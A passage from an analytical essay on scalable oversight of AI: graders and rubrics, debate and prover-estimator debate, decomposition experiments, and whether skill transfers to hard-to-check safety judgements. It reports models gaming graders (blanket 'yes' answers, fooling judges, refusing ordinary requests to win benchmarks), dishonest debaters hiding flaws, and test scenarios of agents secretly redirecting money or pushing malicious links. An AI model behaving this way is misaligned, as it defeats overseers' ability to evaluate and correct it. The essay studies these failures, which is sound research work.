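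RLAC is close to debate, with the critic as the opponent and the validator as the judge. Like *DeepSeekMath-V2*, it relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) applied a related approach to images of a person wearing a new garment, where no reference picture existed. Having the judge list errors gave better results than using a rubric or a direct score, and it needed half as many judge calls as the rubric.

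Searching for faults still leaves gaps. The validator in the biography experiment only confirms that a claim appears in the text and is false, so a biography isn't penalized for leaving out the most important event of a life. The search also requires a person or source that can settle the disputed point. Wikipedia can settle a date of birth, but for the release decision, the critic might object that a small deceptive model is too unlike the new one to be relevant, which no reference work can settle.

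### Do these graders oversee stronger models?

In most of these experiments, the grader was larger than the model it trained or had information the model lacked.

| Study | Model in training (parameters) | Grader | Grader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | 7 billion | GPT-4o-mini | Rubrics, most written from reference answers |
| *Soft-SVeRL* | 7 billion | 20 or 120 billion | Size, and checklists by DeepSeek-R1 |
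| Liu and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | 1.7 to 14 billion | Training on a 120-billion-parameter model's scores |
| Wu and colleagues, biographies | 4 or 8 billion | A critic of equal size | Wikipedia |

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues measured how much the judge's advantage over the model matters. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, using reasoning judges that had no reference answers. The model's average score on competition problems rose from 35.2% to 38.8% when the judge was an untrained copy of the model, and to 43.4% when it was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to judge. Training the small judge barely helped, because it could tell right answers from wrong ones only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They say a judge more capable than the model is essential for large improvements.

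*Soft-SVeRL* reports less encouraging results for judges that are only as capable as the model they grade. When a frozen copy of the starting model answered the checklist, the trained model scored 73.8%, no better than before training. When a single model both did the tasks and answered the checklist, and was trained in both roles at once, it learned to answer yes to almost every checklist question, and its score fell to 55.1%.

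The best evidence that a grader can improve a model beyond the grader's own level comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The judge was a frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model being trained. It compared two stories at a time on one criterion, and the researchers added another criterion every 100 steps to keep the model from exploiting a fixed list. With a fixed rubric, the reward had kept rising while the stories stopped improving. With the changing rubric, human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The frozen copy could presumably train a model to write better than it did because picking the better of two stories is easier than writing it.

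That is oversight of a stronger model, but only a slightly stronger one, and on a task where readers could confirm the result. So far, these graders have mostly been used to steer models of similar or lesser ability, and none of these experiments uses a much weaker grader to judge work that people can't evaluate. Stronger graders can fail too, since Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model fooled judges far more capable than itself.

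Writing the questions may be the harder problem for a weaker overseer. *Soft-SVeRL* ran an early comparison of checklists with the 20-billion-parameter judge. The trained model reached 85.9% with the true list of requirements, 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, and only 75.1% with checklists written by the starting model, little more than a point above where it began. Using the 120-billion-parameter judge with the same weak checklists made up much of the difference, bringing the model to 81.0%. People who write a rubric for a model that knows more than they do are in the starting model's position, and they may not have a stronger judge.

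## Does skill trained on checkable tasks carry over to tasks without a checker?

The mismatch claim holds only if models are fairly capable at tasks that have no checker. If training on mathematics and code improved nothing else, overseers would be unlikely to fall behind models on other tasks. Some skill carries over, but models learn conversation much better when rewarded for the quality of the whole answer. The evidence for hard-to-supervise tasks, such as release decisions, is thin and mostly indirect.

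### Separating the questions from the reward

Developers usually train models on mathematics with a checker and on conversation with a reward model that predicts what people will prefer. So when one model is better at conversation than another, it's hard to know whether the training questions or the reward made the difference. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately.

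The study trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. In some runs a checker compared the final answer with the known one, while in others a reward model scored the whole response without a known answer. All runs used the same training algorithm.

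| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
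| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The first two score columns show the percentage of problems solved. The conversation scores show how often a judge model chose the response over one from a reference model.

After training, the mathematics and code scores hardly depend on the training setup. A model trained only on chat solved about as many MATH500 problems as one trained on mathematics with a checker. On the hardest problems, from the AIME competition, the model trained with a checker did slightly better, solving 14.3% against 11.7%. Training on mathematics also raised the code score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming.

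In conversation, by contrast, training with a checker helped only up to a point. Training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, a large gain given that the training included no conversation. But General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 12.7 points when training on web questions but only 4.4 when training on mathematics, probably because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ less in quality.

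The pattern held in a model twice the size, where chat training scored 63.6 on AlpacaEval and the two runs with a checker scored 35.6 and 32.5. The chat-trained model wrote longer answers, but the pattern remained after adjusting for length and formatting. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the runs in the same order but gave lower scores with a smaller gap, 21.9 for chat training and 8.9 for mathematics with a checker.

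These models were small and answered in a single turn, without extended reasoning, after a few hours of training. Leading developers train far larger models on tasks that involve hundreds of actions, where skill may carry over either more or less. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the eventual gain in mathematics. This suggests that the training mainly brought out abilities the starting model already had, and new abilities might not carry over in the same way.

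A more serious limit for the mismatch claim is that the conversation scores measure which answers judge models prefer. The chat-trained model's reward model had learned from human preferences, so its training was close to the test. Such judges can be badly wrong, as when Liu and colleagues' model did well on Arena-Hard after learning to refuse ordinary requests. The study also doesn't include any task on which people can't tell a good response from a bad one, as they usually can in chat.

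### Is research judgement on the same curve?

Research is a harder test because it requires taste, meaning the ability to choose problems, decide which results to trust and recognise a dead end. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that AI was already speeding up its own development. It reported that every capability the company could measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, had "so far followed the same curve". It suggested more cautiously that research taste might be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

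The philosopher Toby Ord replied that skills without a checker follow a different curve that levels off lower. If so, models' rapid progress in mathematics and code is a poor guide to how good they will become at judgement. This disagreement about the future depends heavily on what Anthropic has measured so far.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. The task was open-ended in that nobody told Claude how to proceed, but anyone could check whether the crashes had stopped. Ord could accept all of this progress and still expect skills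 whose results nobody can check to plateau at a lower level.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly in a separate study, using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher chose better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

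The 64% comes only from moments when the researchers' choices were already known to be poor, so it doesn't show that the model had better judgement than the researchers. A footnote describes the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and in those the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

We can combine the two figures to get a rough idea of what they imply. Suppose a share *q* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. The model would then choose better more than half the time only if

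$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q) > 0.5, \quad\text{which means}\quad q > 0.68$$

So detours would have to make up more than two thirds of researchers' decisions before the model did better than them overall. This calculation is simplified, because many decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and the 20% seems to cover several models.

Anthropic uses the researchers' choices as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time, and doesn't present the test as a fair contest. The test is better suited to comparing models because they all faced the same moments. Even so, with 129 moments, each percentage is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and a rise from 51% to 64% is consistent with either continued improvement or a plateau at 70%.

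Another problem is that nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out, though it knew the result of the researcher's choice. A suggestion that sounded sensible but would have wasted a week could win the comparison. The judge was also another copy of Claude, although the 20% result shows that it didn't simply favour models.

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, conversational skill levelled off under a checker, much as we would expect from Ord's view and Wei's verifier's law. But it rose again when the researchers changed the reward, so the plateau came from that combination of task and reward rather than a fixed limit on the skill. Whether research judgement has a lower plateau may therefore depend on whether developers can find a good reward for it. They often can when a decision leads to an experiment within days. When the decision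 is whether to release a model, they may never find out in time whether it was right, so a lower plateau seems more likely there.

Anthropic concedes part of Ord's case. It reports "large performance gaps" when Claude has to choose goals, and says the judgement of a great researcher might not come from more data and computing power, though it thinks this unlikely. It also argues that such judgement may matter less than people suppose, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be true of making models more capable, but it is less reassuring for safety, where problems often cause no visible failure.

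### Which research tasks do agents finish?

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Agents' success rates on real work from OpenAI's researchers had generally risen since January. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

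EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the next set of figures, released in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

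If ease of checking explained this difference, we would expect the opposite. Serving code is fairly easy to test, because an engineer can run it, time it and compare its outputs with the original model's. It's harder to establish that an agent watching a training run noticed every problem, because a missed problem might come to light weeks later or never.

A result from Anthropic makes the low figure for serving code more puzzling. Whenever the company releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system, and the faster code must pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic's test is self-contained, while serving code calls for some of the same skills but has to fit into a large system that many other people are changing. Whether a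 task is self-contained may matter as much as whether it has a checker.

A success rate can also look better than it is when the work is hard to check. Somebody usually notices when serving code fails, but a session in which a monitoring agent misses a problem may look like a success. Some of the gap between 79% and 25% could come from failures that nobody found, though we can't work out how much from these figures. A proper test of the explanation would compare many kinds of task at the same length and difficulty.

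OpenAI's method also leaves out much of what the mismatch claim is about. Its September analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which is sensible when calculating a success rate, but tasks without a checker are the most likely to have uncertain outcomes. The rising percentages also don't measure ability alone, because OpenAI changed its method for the November figures and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, for instance by learning which tasks agents do well.

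Researchers' impressions cover a little of what the percentages miss. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said the company's coding agent had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Interviews are weak evidence, but there is little other evidence about the part of research that nobody can score. These interviews suggest that models are behind people there but catching up.

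Benchmark results probably overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability, using benchmark scores and internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The lack of checkers may explain some of this gap, but real work also involves vague instructions and unfamiliar code, and the estimates use different methods. Still, a gap that large is a reason not to infer a model's research judgement from its benchmark scores.

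### Does success at writing predict success at safety research?

Models write well, even though writing has no checker. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that broad training has already carried skill from checkable tasks to fuzzy ones, or that it will eventually carry skill to judgements about safety. They cite a February 2026 interview between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for the view that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will generalise to the rest.

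They object that writing is easy to supervise. People can't define a good paragraph, but they recognise one reliably enough to train a model, so feedback on writing and similar tasks explains the model's writing skill better than transfer from mathematics does. That explanation isn't reassuring for tasks that are hard to supervise, because if reviewers systematically approve a certain kind of mistaken safety argument, their feedback will teach the model to make it.

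The results from Yin and colleagues partly support this account. On AlpacaEval, training on mathematics with a checker produced 45% of the gain that came from training on chat with a reward model. The direct feedback accounts for the rest. But the 45% is the best evidence for the other side, because the model achieved it without any feedback on conversation. Some of it may be less impressive than it looks, since the starting model had barely learned to answer requests and any training that taught it to address the question would help.

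A better argument than the one about writing for expecting broad training to generalise is that a long task with a checkable result can also train judgement. An agent trying to make a program 50 times faster has to decide which ideas to pursue, which measurements to trust and when to give up. These skills are close to what Anthropic calls research taste. The reward depends only on the final speed, but good decisions make a high speed more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its work and backtrack in this way, though neither was directly rewarded. If developers train a model on thousands of such tasks in different fields, a general skill at weighing evidence might be easier for it to learn than separate habits for each field.

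It seems plausible that skill trained on checkable tasks carries over to the parts of safety research that resemble other research, such as noticing a flaw in an experiment. This is less convincing for the final judgement. Outcome rewards teach a model to reach results that pass the check, and when the checker is partial, that includes exploiting its gaps. A model may also be able to weigh evidence well but still write what reviewers like to read, if their approval earned the reward.

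Developers could try to choose checkable tasks closer to the real one, which Bowkis and colleagues call training proxies. Suppose we want a model to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. Nobody can score the design directly, but we could train the model to predict the known results of existing honesty tests. To predict them well, it might have to learn what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly, which could help it design a better experiment.

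The weakness is that the predictor learns only how other models behave on those tests. If a deceptive model can pass them, the predictor will learn to forecast the pass and will score very well. To find out whether it had also become good at designing experiments, someone would need to judge its designs, which was the original problem. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions: a theory of generalisation good enough to predict what a proxy teaches, or better methods of judging the real task, such as scalable oversight.

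A demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates the risk. A team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and how to score it. The agents did very well on this measurable version, but a further test showed that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

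The researchers could run that further test because they could try the method on a larger model and see the result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing judgement in a similar way. Agents would get the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and their success in carrying the work forward would be compared with people's. This would show how agents handle decisions whose consequences are now known. It could cover a release decision only if developers later learned whether the released model had been scheming.

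## Can splitting a judgement into parts make it reliable?

Splitting works perfectly for a Lean proof because a program can check every step, and the proof is correct if all the steps are. Few other judgements can be split this well. The smaller questions may be as disputed as the original one, the answers may all depend on the same assumption, or the mistake may be in a part that nobody can find. Splitting can still help, and experiments in 2026 suggest that it helps most when it leads a judge to a specific claim the judge can check.

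### When the smallest questions still need judgement

The 2018 proposals assume that one person can correctly answer each question at the bottom of the tree. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this holds for safety research, where experts will still disagree about some of the smallest questions.

Suppose researchers train a small model to lie whenever it sees a certain keyword, and a lie detector catches it 95% of the time. Would the detector also catch a large new model lying? A competent person can check whether the researchers ran the detector properly and calculated the 95% correctly. But the overseer also has to judge whether the detector would respond the same way to a model that learned to deceive on its own as to one that people trained to lie. It's hard to think of a smaller question that would settle this, and a wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

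Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition is still useful if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. They leave open whether this is true of safety research. Even if it is, combining the parts may not give a more accurate overall judgement. Suppose a reviewer who judges a whole safety case at once is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that a tree splits the case into ten questions, each of which people answer correctly 95% of the time, and that the conclusion depends on all ten. If the errors are independent, all ten answers will be right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. To reach 70%, people would have to get each question right about 96.5% of the time.

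Developers can also try to improve the judgements, for example by training the judges or having experts review each other's reasoning in a structured way. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to fall short because there is a limit to how good human judgement can get.

One mistake in a tree does less damage when several branches each support the conclusion on their own, but only if the branches are independent of each other.

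### When ten studies share one assumption

Suppose ten studies each favour the view that a new model is safe by 3 to 1, meaning that each result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. Before seeing them, the overseer thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If the studies are independent, the overseer can multiply the odds:

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049 \text{ to } 1$$

This makes the probability that the model is safe more than 99.99%.

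Now suppose all ten studies rest on the same assumption, so that anyone who has seen one of them learns nothing from the other nine. The odds that the model is safe are then only 3 to 1, and the risk that it is unsafe rises from about 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 4. A reviewer who checked each study separately would miss this, because no study contains a mistake.

In between, the answer depends on how many independent lines of evidence the ten studies really contain:

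| Independent lines of evidence | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |

Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ten papers all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. They expect such overlaps to be common in automated research, because the agents that write the papers may share weights and training data, the people who review the papers may share biases, and all may use the same methods. Some overlaps are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique to look inside a model, but others are hard to see because a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do.

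The overlaps can also change suddenly. For example, researchers might reasonably assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If a later model learns to do so, every paper that relied on that assumption fails at the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods can't yet handle a safety assessment. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion is true if all its parts are. A safety assessment has to combine the probabilities of its parts, which the overseer can't do correctly without knowing how the parts depend on each other. The same problem limits how much noise a rubric can remove by averaging, but a mistake in a safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

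The overseer could rely on a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its lessons. The developers would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have much less to read, but if the original papers all shared a false assumption, the new studies could share it too and still score well. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network showing which claims depend on which. This helps with known dependencies, but the network would leave out any assumption that nobody had noticed.

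### When nobody can find the flaw

In the debate about how many primes lie below a million, Bob could recount the primes in each half of the range, so he always knew which of Alice's numbers to challenge. With some false arguments, he can't tell which part to challenge.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob knows that it isn't, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one claim is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody has published a practical way to do that for a well-chosen number of this size. If he guesses, he'll almost certainly challenge a true claim and lose.

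This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains that a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in a part of the argument that is easy to write but extremely hard to refute.

This problem leaves the judge without a good rule. If the judge accepts any argument in which Bob fails to find the flaw, Alice can win with false claims, but if the judge distrusts such arguments, honest debaters will lose too. An honest debater could offer the same thousand claims about a number that really is prime, and they would look no different to the judge.

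In this example the judge could run the quick test and ignore the debate, but there is no quick test for a release decision. A model might support its advice with hundreds of experiments, and a sceptic might have good reasons to doubt the conclusion without knowing which experiment was misleading. Lying is then much easier than refuting the lie, which is the opposite of what Irving and colleagues had hoped.

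### What prover-estimator debate promises

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with hidden flaws. As Guan and Hou describe it, the debate works as follows:

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. The prover picks the sub-claim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and splits that one further.
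4. When a sub-claim is simple enough, a trusted judge settles it, and the result determines the rewards.

The estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. For Alice's thousand ranges, it could give each claim a probability of 99.9%, which is a fair estimate for someone who suspects that one claim is false but can't tell which, so the prover has no obvious mistake to exploit. If the estimator treats the claims as independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is a good reason not to accept the conclusion.

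In theory, a prover who makes true claims and splits them well can expect to gain, and one who makes false claims can expect to lose. This holds only under certain assumptions:

- The estimator is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% are true, and it responds as well as possible to the prover's strategy.
- The prover can support a true claim in a manageable number of splits, ending in sub-claims that the judge can settle correctly.
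- The argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't greatly change the verdict on the whole.

The stability requirement rules out the thousand-range argument even when the number is prime, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% takes the conclusion from certain to doubtful. An honest prover then has to find a more stable argument, which may not exist for some true claims. The protocol protects the judge partly by giving up on those claims. The judge also has to be right about the smallest sub-claims, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it would be in safety research.

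### What happened when models tried it

Guan and Hou trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play both roles. The models debated questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset based on passages of several thousand words, and more capable models acted as the trusted judge. The estimator was trained to reduce its squared error, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability it gave and *y* is 1 if the sub-claim was true and 0 if it was false. An estimator that always answers 50% has an error of 0.25, so one that learns anything useful should have a lower error.

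The models learned very little. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the larger models' errors kept fluctuating. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator rated every sub-claim close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage. The provers also had trouble splitting claims. One prover's first sub-claim didn't represent the original claim, and its second had little to do with the first.

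Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory without models learning to play it honestly. That is a fair warning, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about hidden flaws. The debates were short, and nobody planted a flaw to see whether the estimator would resist it. The models were also far weaker than the ones developers would want to oversee. In their abstract, Guan and Hou call the mismatch between incentives and learning "fundamental", but in their discussion they say the results don't refute the protocol.

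### When people answer the sub-questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of decomposition with people. The study used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual knowledge, reasoning, long stories and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people without special expertise answered the questions. Excluding one source that was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the test questions right and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%.

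The team then chose 191 questions on which the model was least confident. For each one, the model wrote and answered an average of about nine smaller questions. A person answered any smaller question on which the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. Xu and colleagues used some of the 191 questions to set up their methods and reported results on the other 122. The table compares people working alone, the split method and the model working alone.

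| Questions | Number | People alone | Split between model and people | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact searches (FACTS Search) | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 50% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Deception: Hidden Agenda | 7 | 57.1% | 0% | 85.7% |
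| Deception: SHADE-Arena | 6 | 16.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Deception: Web of Lies | 4 | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

Splitting the work raised accuracy by 10, 25 and 18 points over people alone on three sets of questions, but the samples were small, so the gains were only two, four and two extra correct answers. Xu and colleagues report no change on the deception sets in their introduction, but their detailed results show that accuracy there fell to zero, with drops of 57, 17 and 100 points. Across all 122 questions, splitting the work made the overall result worse.

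Decomposition failed on the deception questions because the model wrote sub-questions about the topic of the conversation instead of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model wrote ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about the tutor's behaviour. In another, an agent was secretly moving money to an unauthorised account, and the model wrote 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns. It was confident in all its answers, so it didn't ask a person for any. People could still change what it had written, but none of the questions was about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously.

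The deception questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half of them right. Getting all 17 wrong suggests that the final answers often didn't address the question.

The fact searches are the best evidence for splitting, because the combined method beat both the people and the model. A typical question asked for a politician who joined the BBC's council in the same year that something else happened, which takes one search for the year and another for the politician. Almost half of the smaller questions went to people, who could look up the answers the model was unsure of. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting also gave people something to search for, and they got two very specialised questions right, including one about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata.

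The gain on long stories is less impressive because the method mostly replaced people's answers with the model's. People answered only 0.5% of the smaller questions, and the result matched the model's own.

On the science questions, people couldn't supply the missing knowledge. The only question answered correctly was a chemistry problem that already came as a sequence of steps. The others required considering several expert facts together, for example to find a molecular structure that fit several measurements. In some cases the model was at least 90% confident in its answer to every smaller question and still got the final answer wrong.

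Xu and colleagues tested only one model, one way of splitting the questions, and people without expert training. Scientists might have done much better on the science questions. The deception result seems easier to fix, because the model could have generated questions about the assistant's behaviour.

### Does a better split fix it?

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the failure that Xu and colleagues found. They made the model state the overall aim and explain how each smaller question served it. People reviewed the model's answers, filled in missing ones and checked the final result. On 106 SHADE-Arena transcripts, accuracy was 71.7%, compared with about 61% for people without help, so the failure is avoidable. But Gemini 3 Flash, the model that wrote the smaller questions, also scored 71.7% on its own.

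Over all 3,957 questions, the method raised people's accuracy only from 62.5% to 64.5%. It also made them worse at correcting the model. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 points when Gemini was right but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when it was wrong. That loss is serious despite the small average gain, because a human overseer is most useful when the model is wrong. Shi and colleagues collected the results from separate groups and can't show that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group.

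One example shows how a list of small questions can mislead people. A user had asked about the bad effects of music on hormones, and people had to choose the better of two replies. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a movie the user had watched. Gemini had answered three smaller questions, concluding that the user's message didn't mention a movie, that the reply therefore contained an irrelevant or invented reference, and that the other reply was better. All three people who saw these answers agreed with Gemini, while all three who worked without them chose the reply that mentioned the movie, which the original user had also preferred.

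The study didn't show people the earlier conversation, where the movie had probably come up. Gemini's three steps towards a conclusion all assumed that it hadn't, so they would be right or wrong together, like the ten safety studies. Many people also had little left to decide. On one set of questions about culture, the model had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

### One critic and a weaker judge

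In debate, an opponent who wants to find a mistake chooses the sub-question. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the first experiments, in which people debated questions about long stories in one or two turns, didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy. A later study found that debate helped when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

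*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with models in every role. A strong model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated answers after hearing only from the model that wrote them. The judge could see the whole problem and answer in both setups, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

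The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, it raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In one of these pairs, the gain fell from 14 points to about 7 with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from approving fewer wrong answers, which matters in training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

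A single critique provided nearly all of debate's benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, in which the two sides answered each other, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time in the pairs where debate helped.

A critique can help a judge reject a faulty program without solving the original problem. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of the study, describes a program that had to build a tree, a network that branches out from one root, with a given total. To get the total, you count each of the tree's *n* points together with everything below it, then add up the counts. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried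 three points with a total of 3, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

In another case, a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0, and the critic reported the error. The judge made a table of checks that included 0, but based that check on a special rule the program didn't contain. It overruled the critic with high confidence.

This difference appeared throughout the study. In the three successful pairs, judges almost always checked the work themselves. In one of the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only 31% with one, because it tended to summarise what the critic had said. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't rule out the simpler explanation that the successful pairs contained more capable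 models. All the problems had answers that a program could check, so the study doesn't show that a critic would help on tasks without a checker.

### Does the critic help during training?

A critic that helps with a fixed set of answers may not help when training changes both the answers and the critic. Kenton and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics. One model wrote solutions and acted as the critic, and a smaller model, which stayed unchanged during training, judged the solutions. If the judge gave a solution a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. The researchers used an answer key to measure the results, but not for training.

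Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training on the answer key. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, so it helped train a model somewhat better than itself.

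In early runs of debate training by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. They fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words, but the limit also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. They think debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a similar study by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections.

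A second round of argument also helped more in training than in the study by Elasky and colleagues. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it faster, but letting the model answer the critic made up for this.

### Which judgements divide well?

Splitting a judgement works best when one small finding can settle the large question. For example, a single input that makes a program fail proves that the program is wrong. Chains of facts also divide well, because people can look up each fact separately. In a long document, a good sub-question can direct the judge to the right page.

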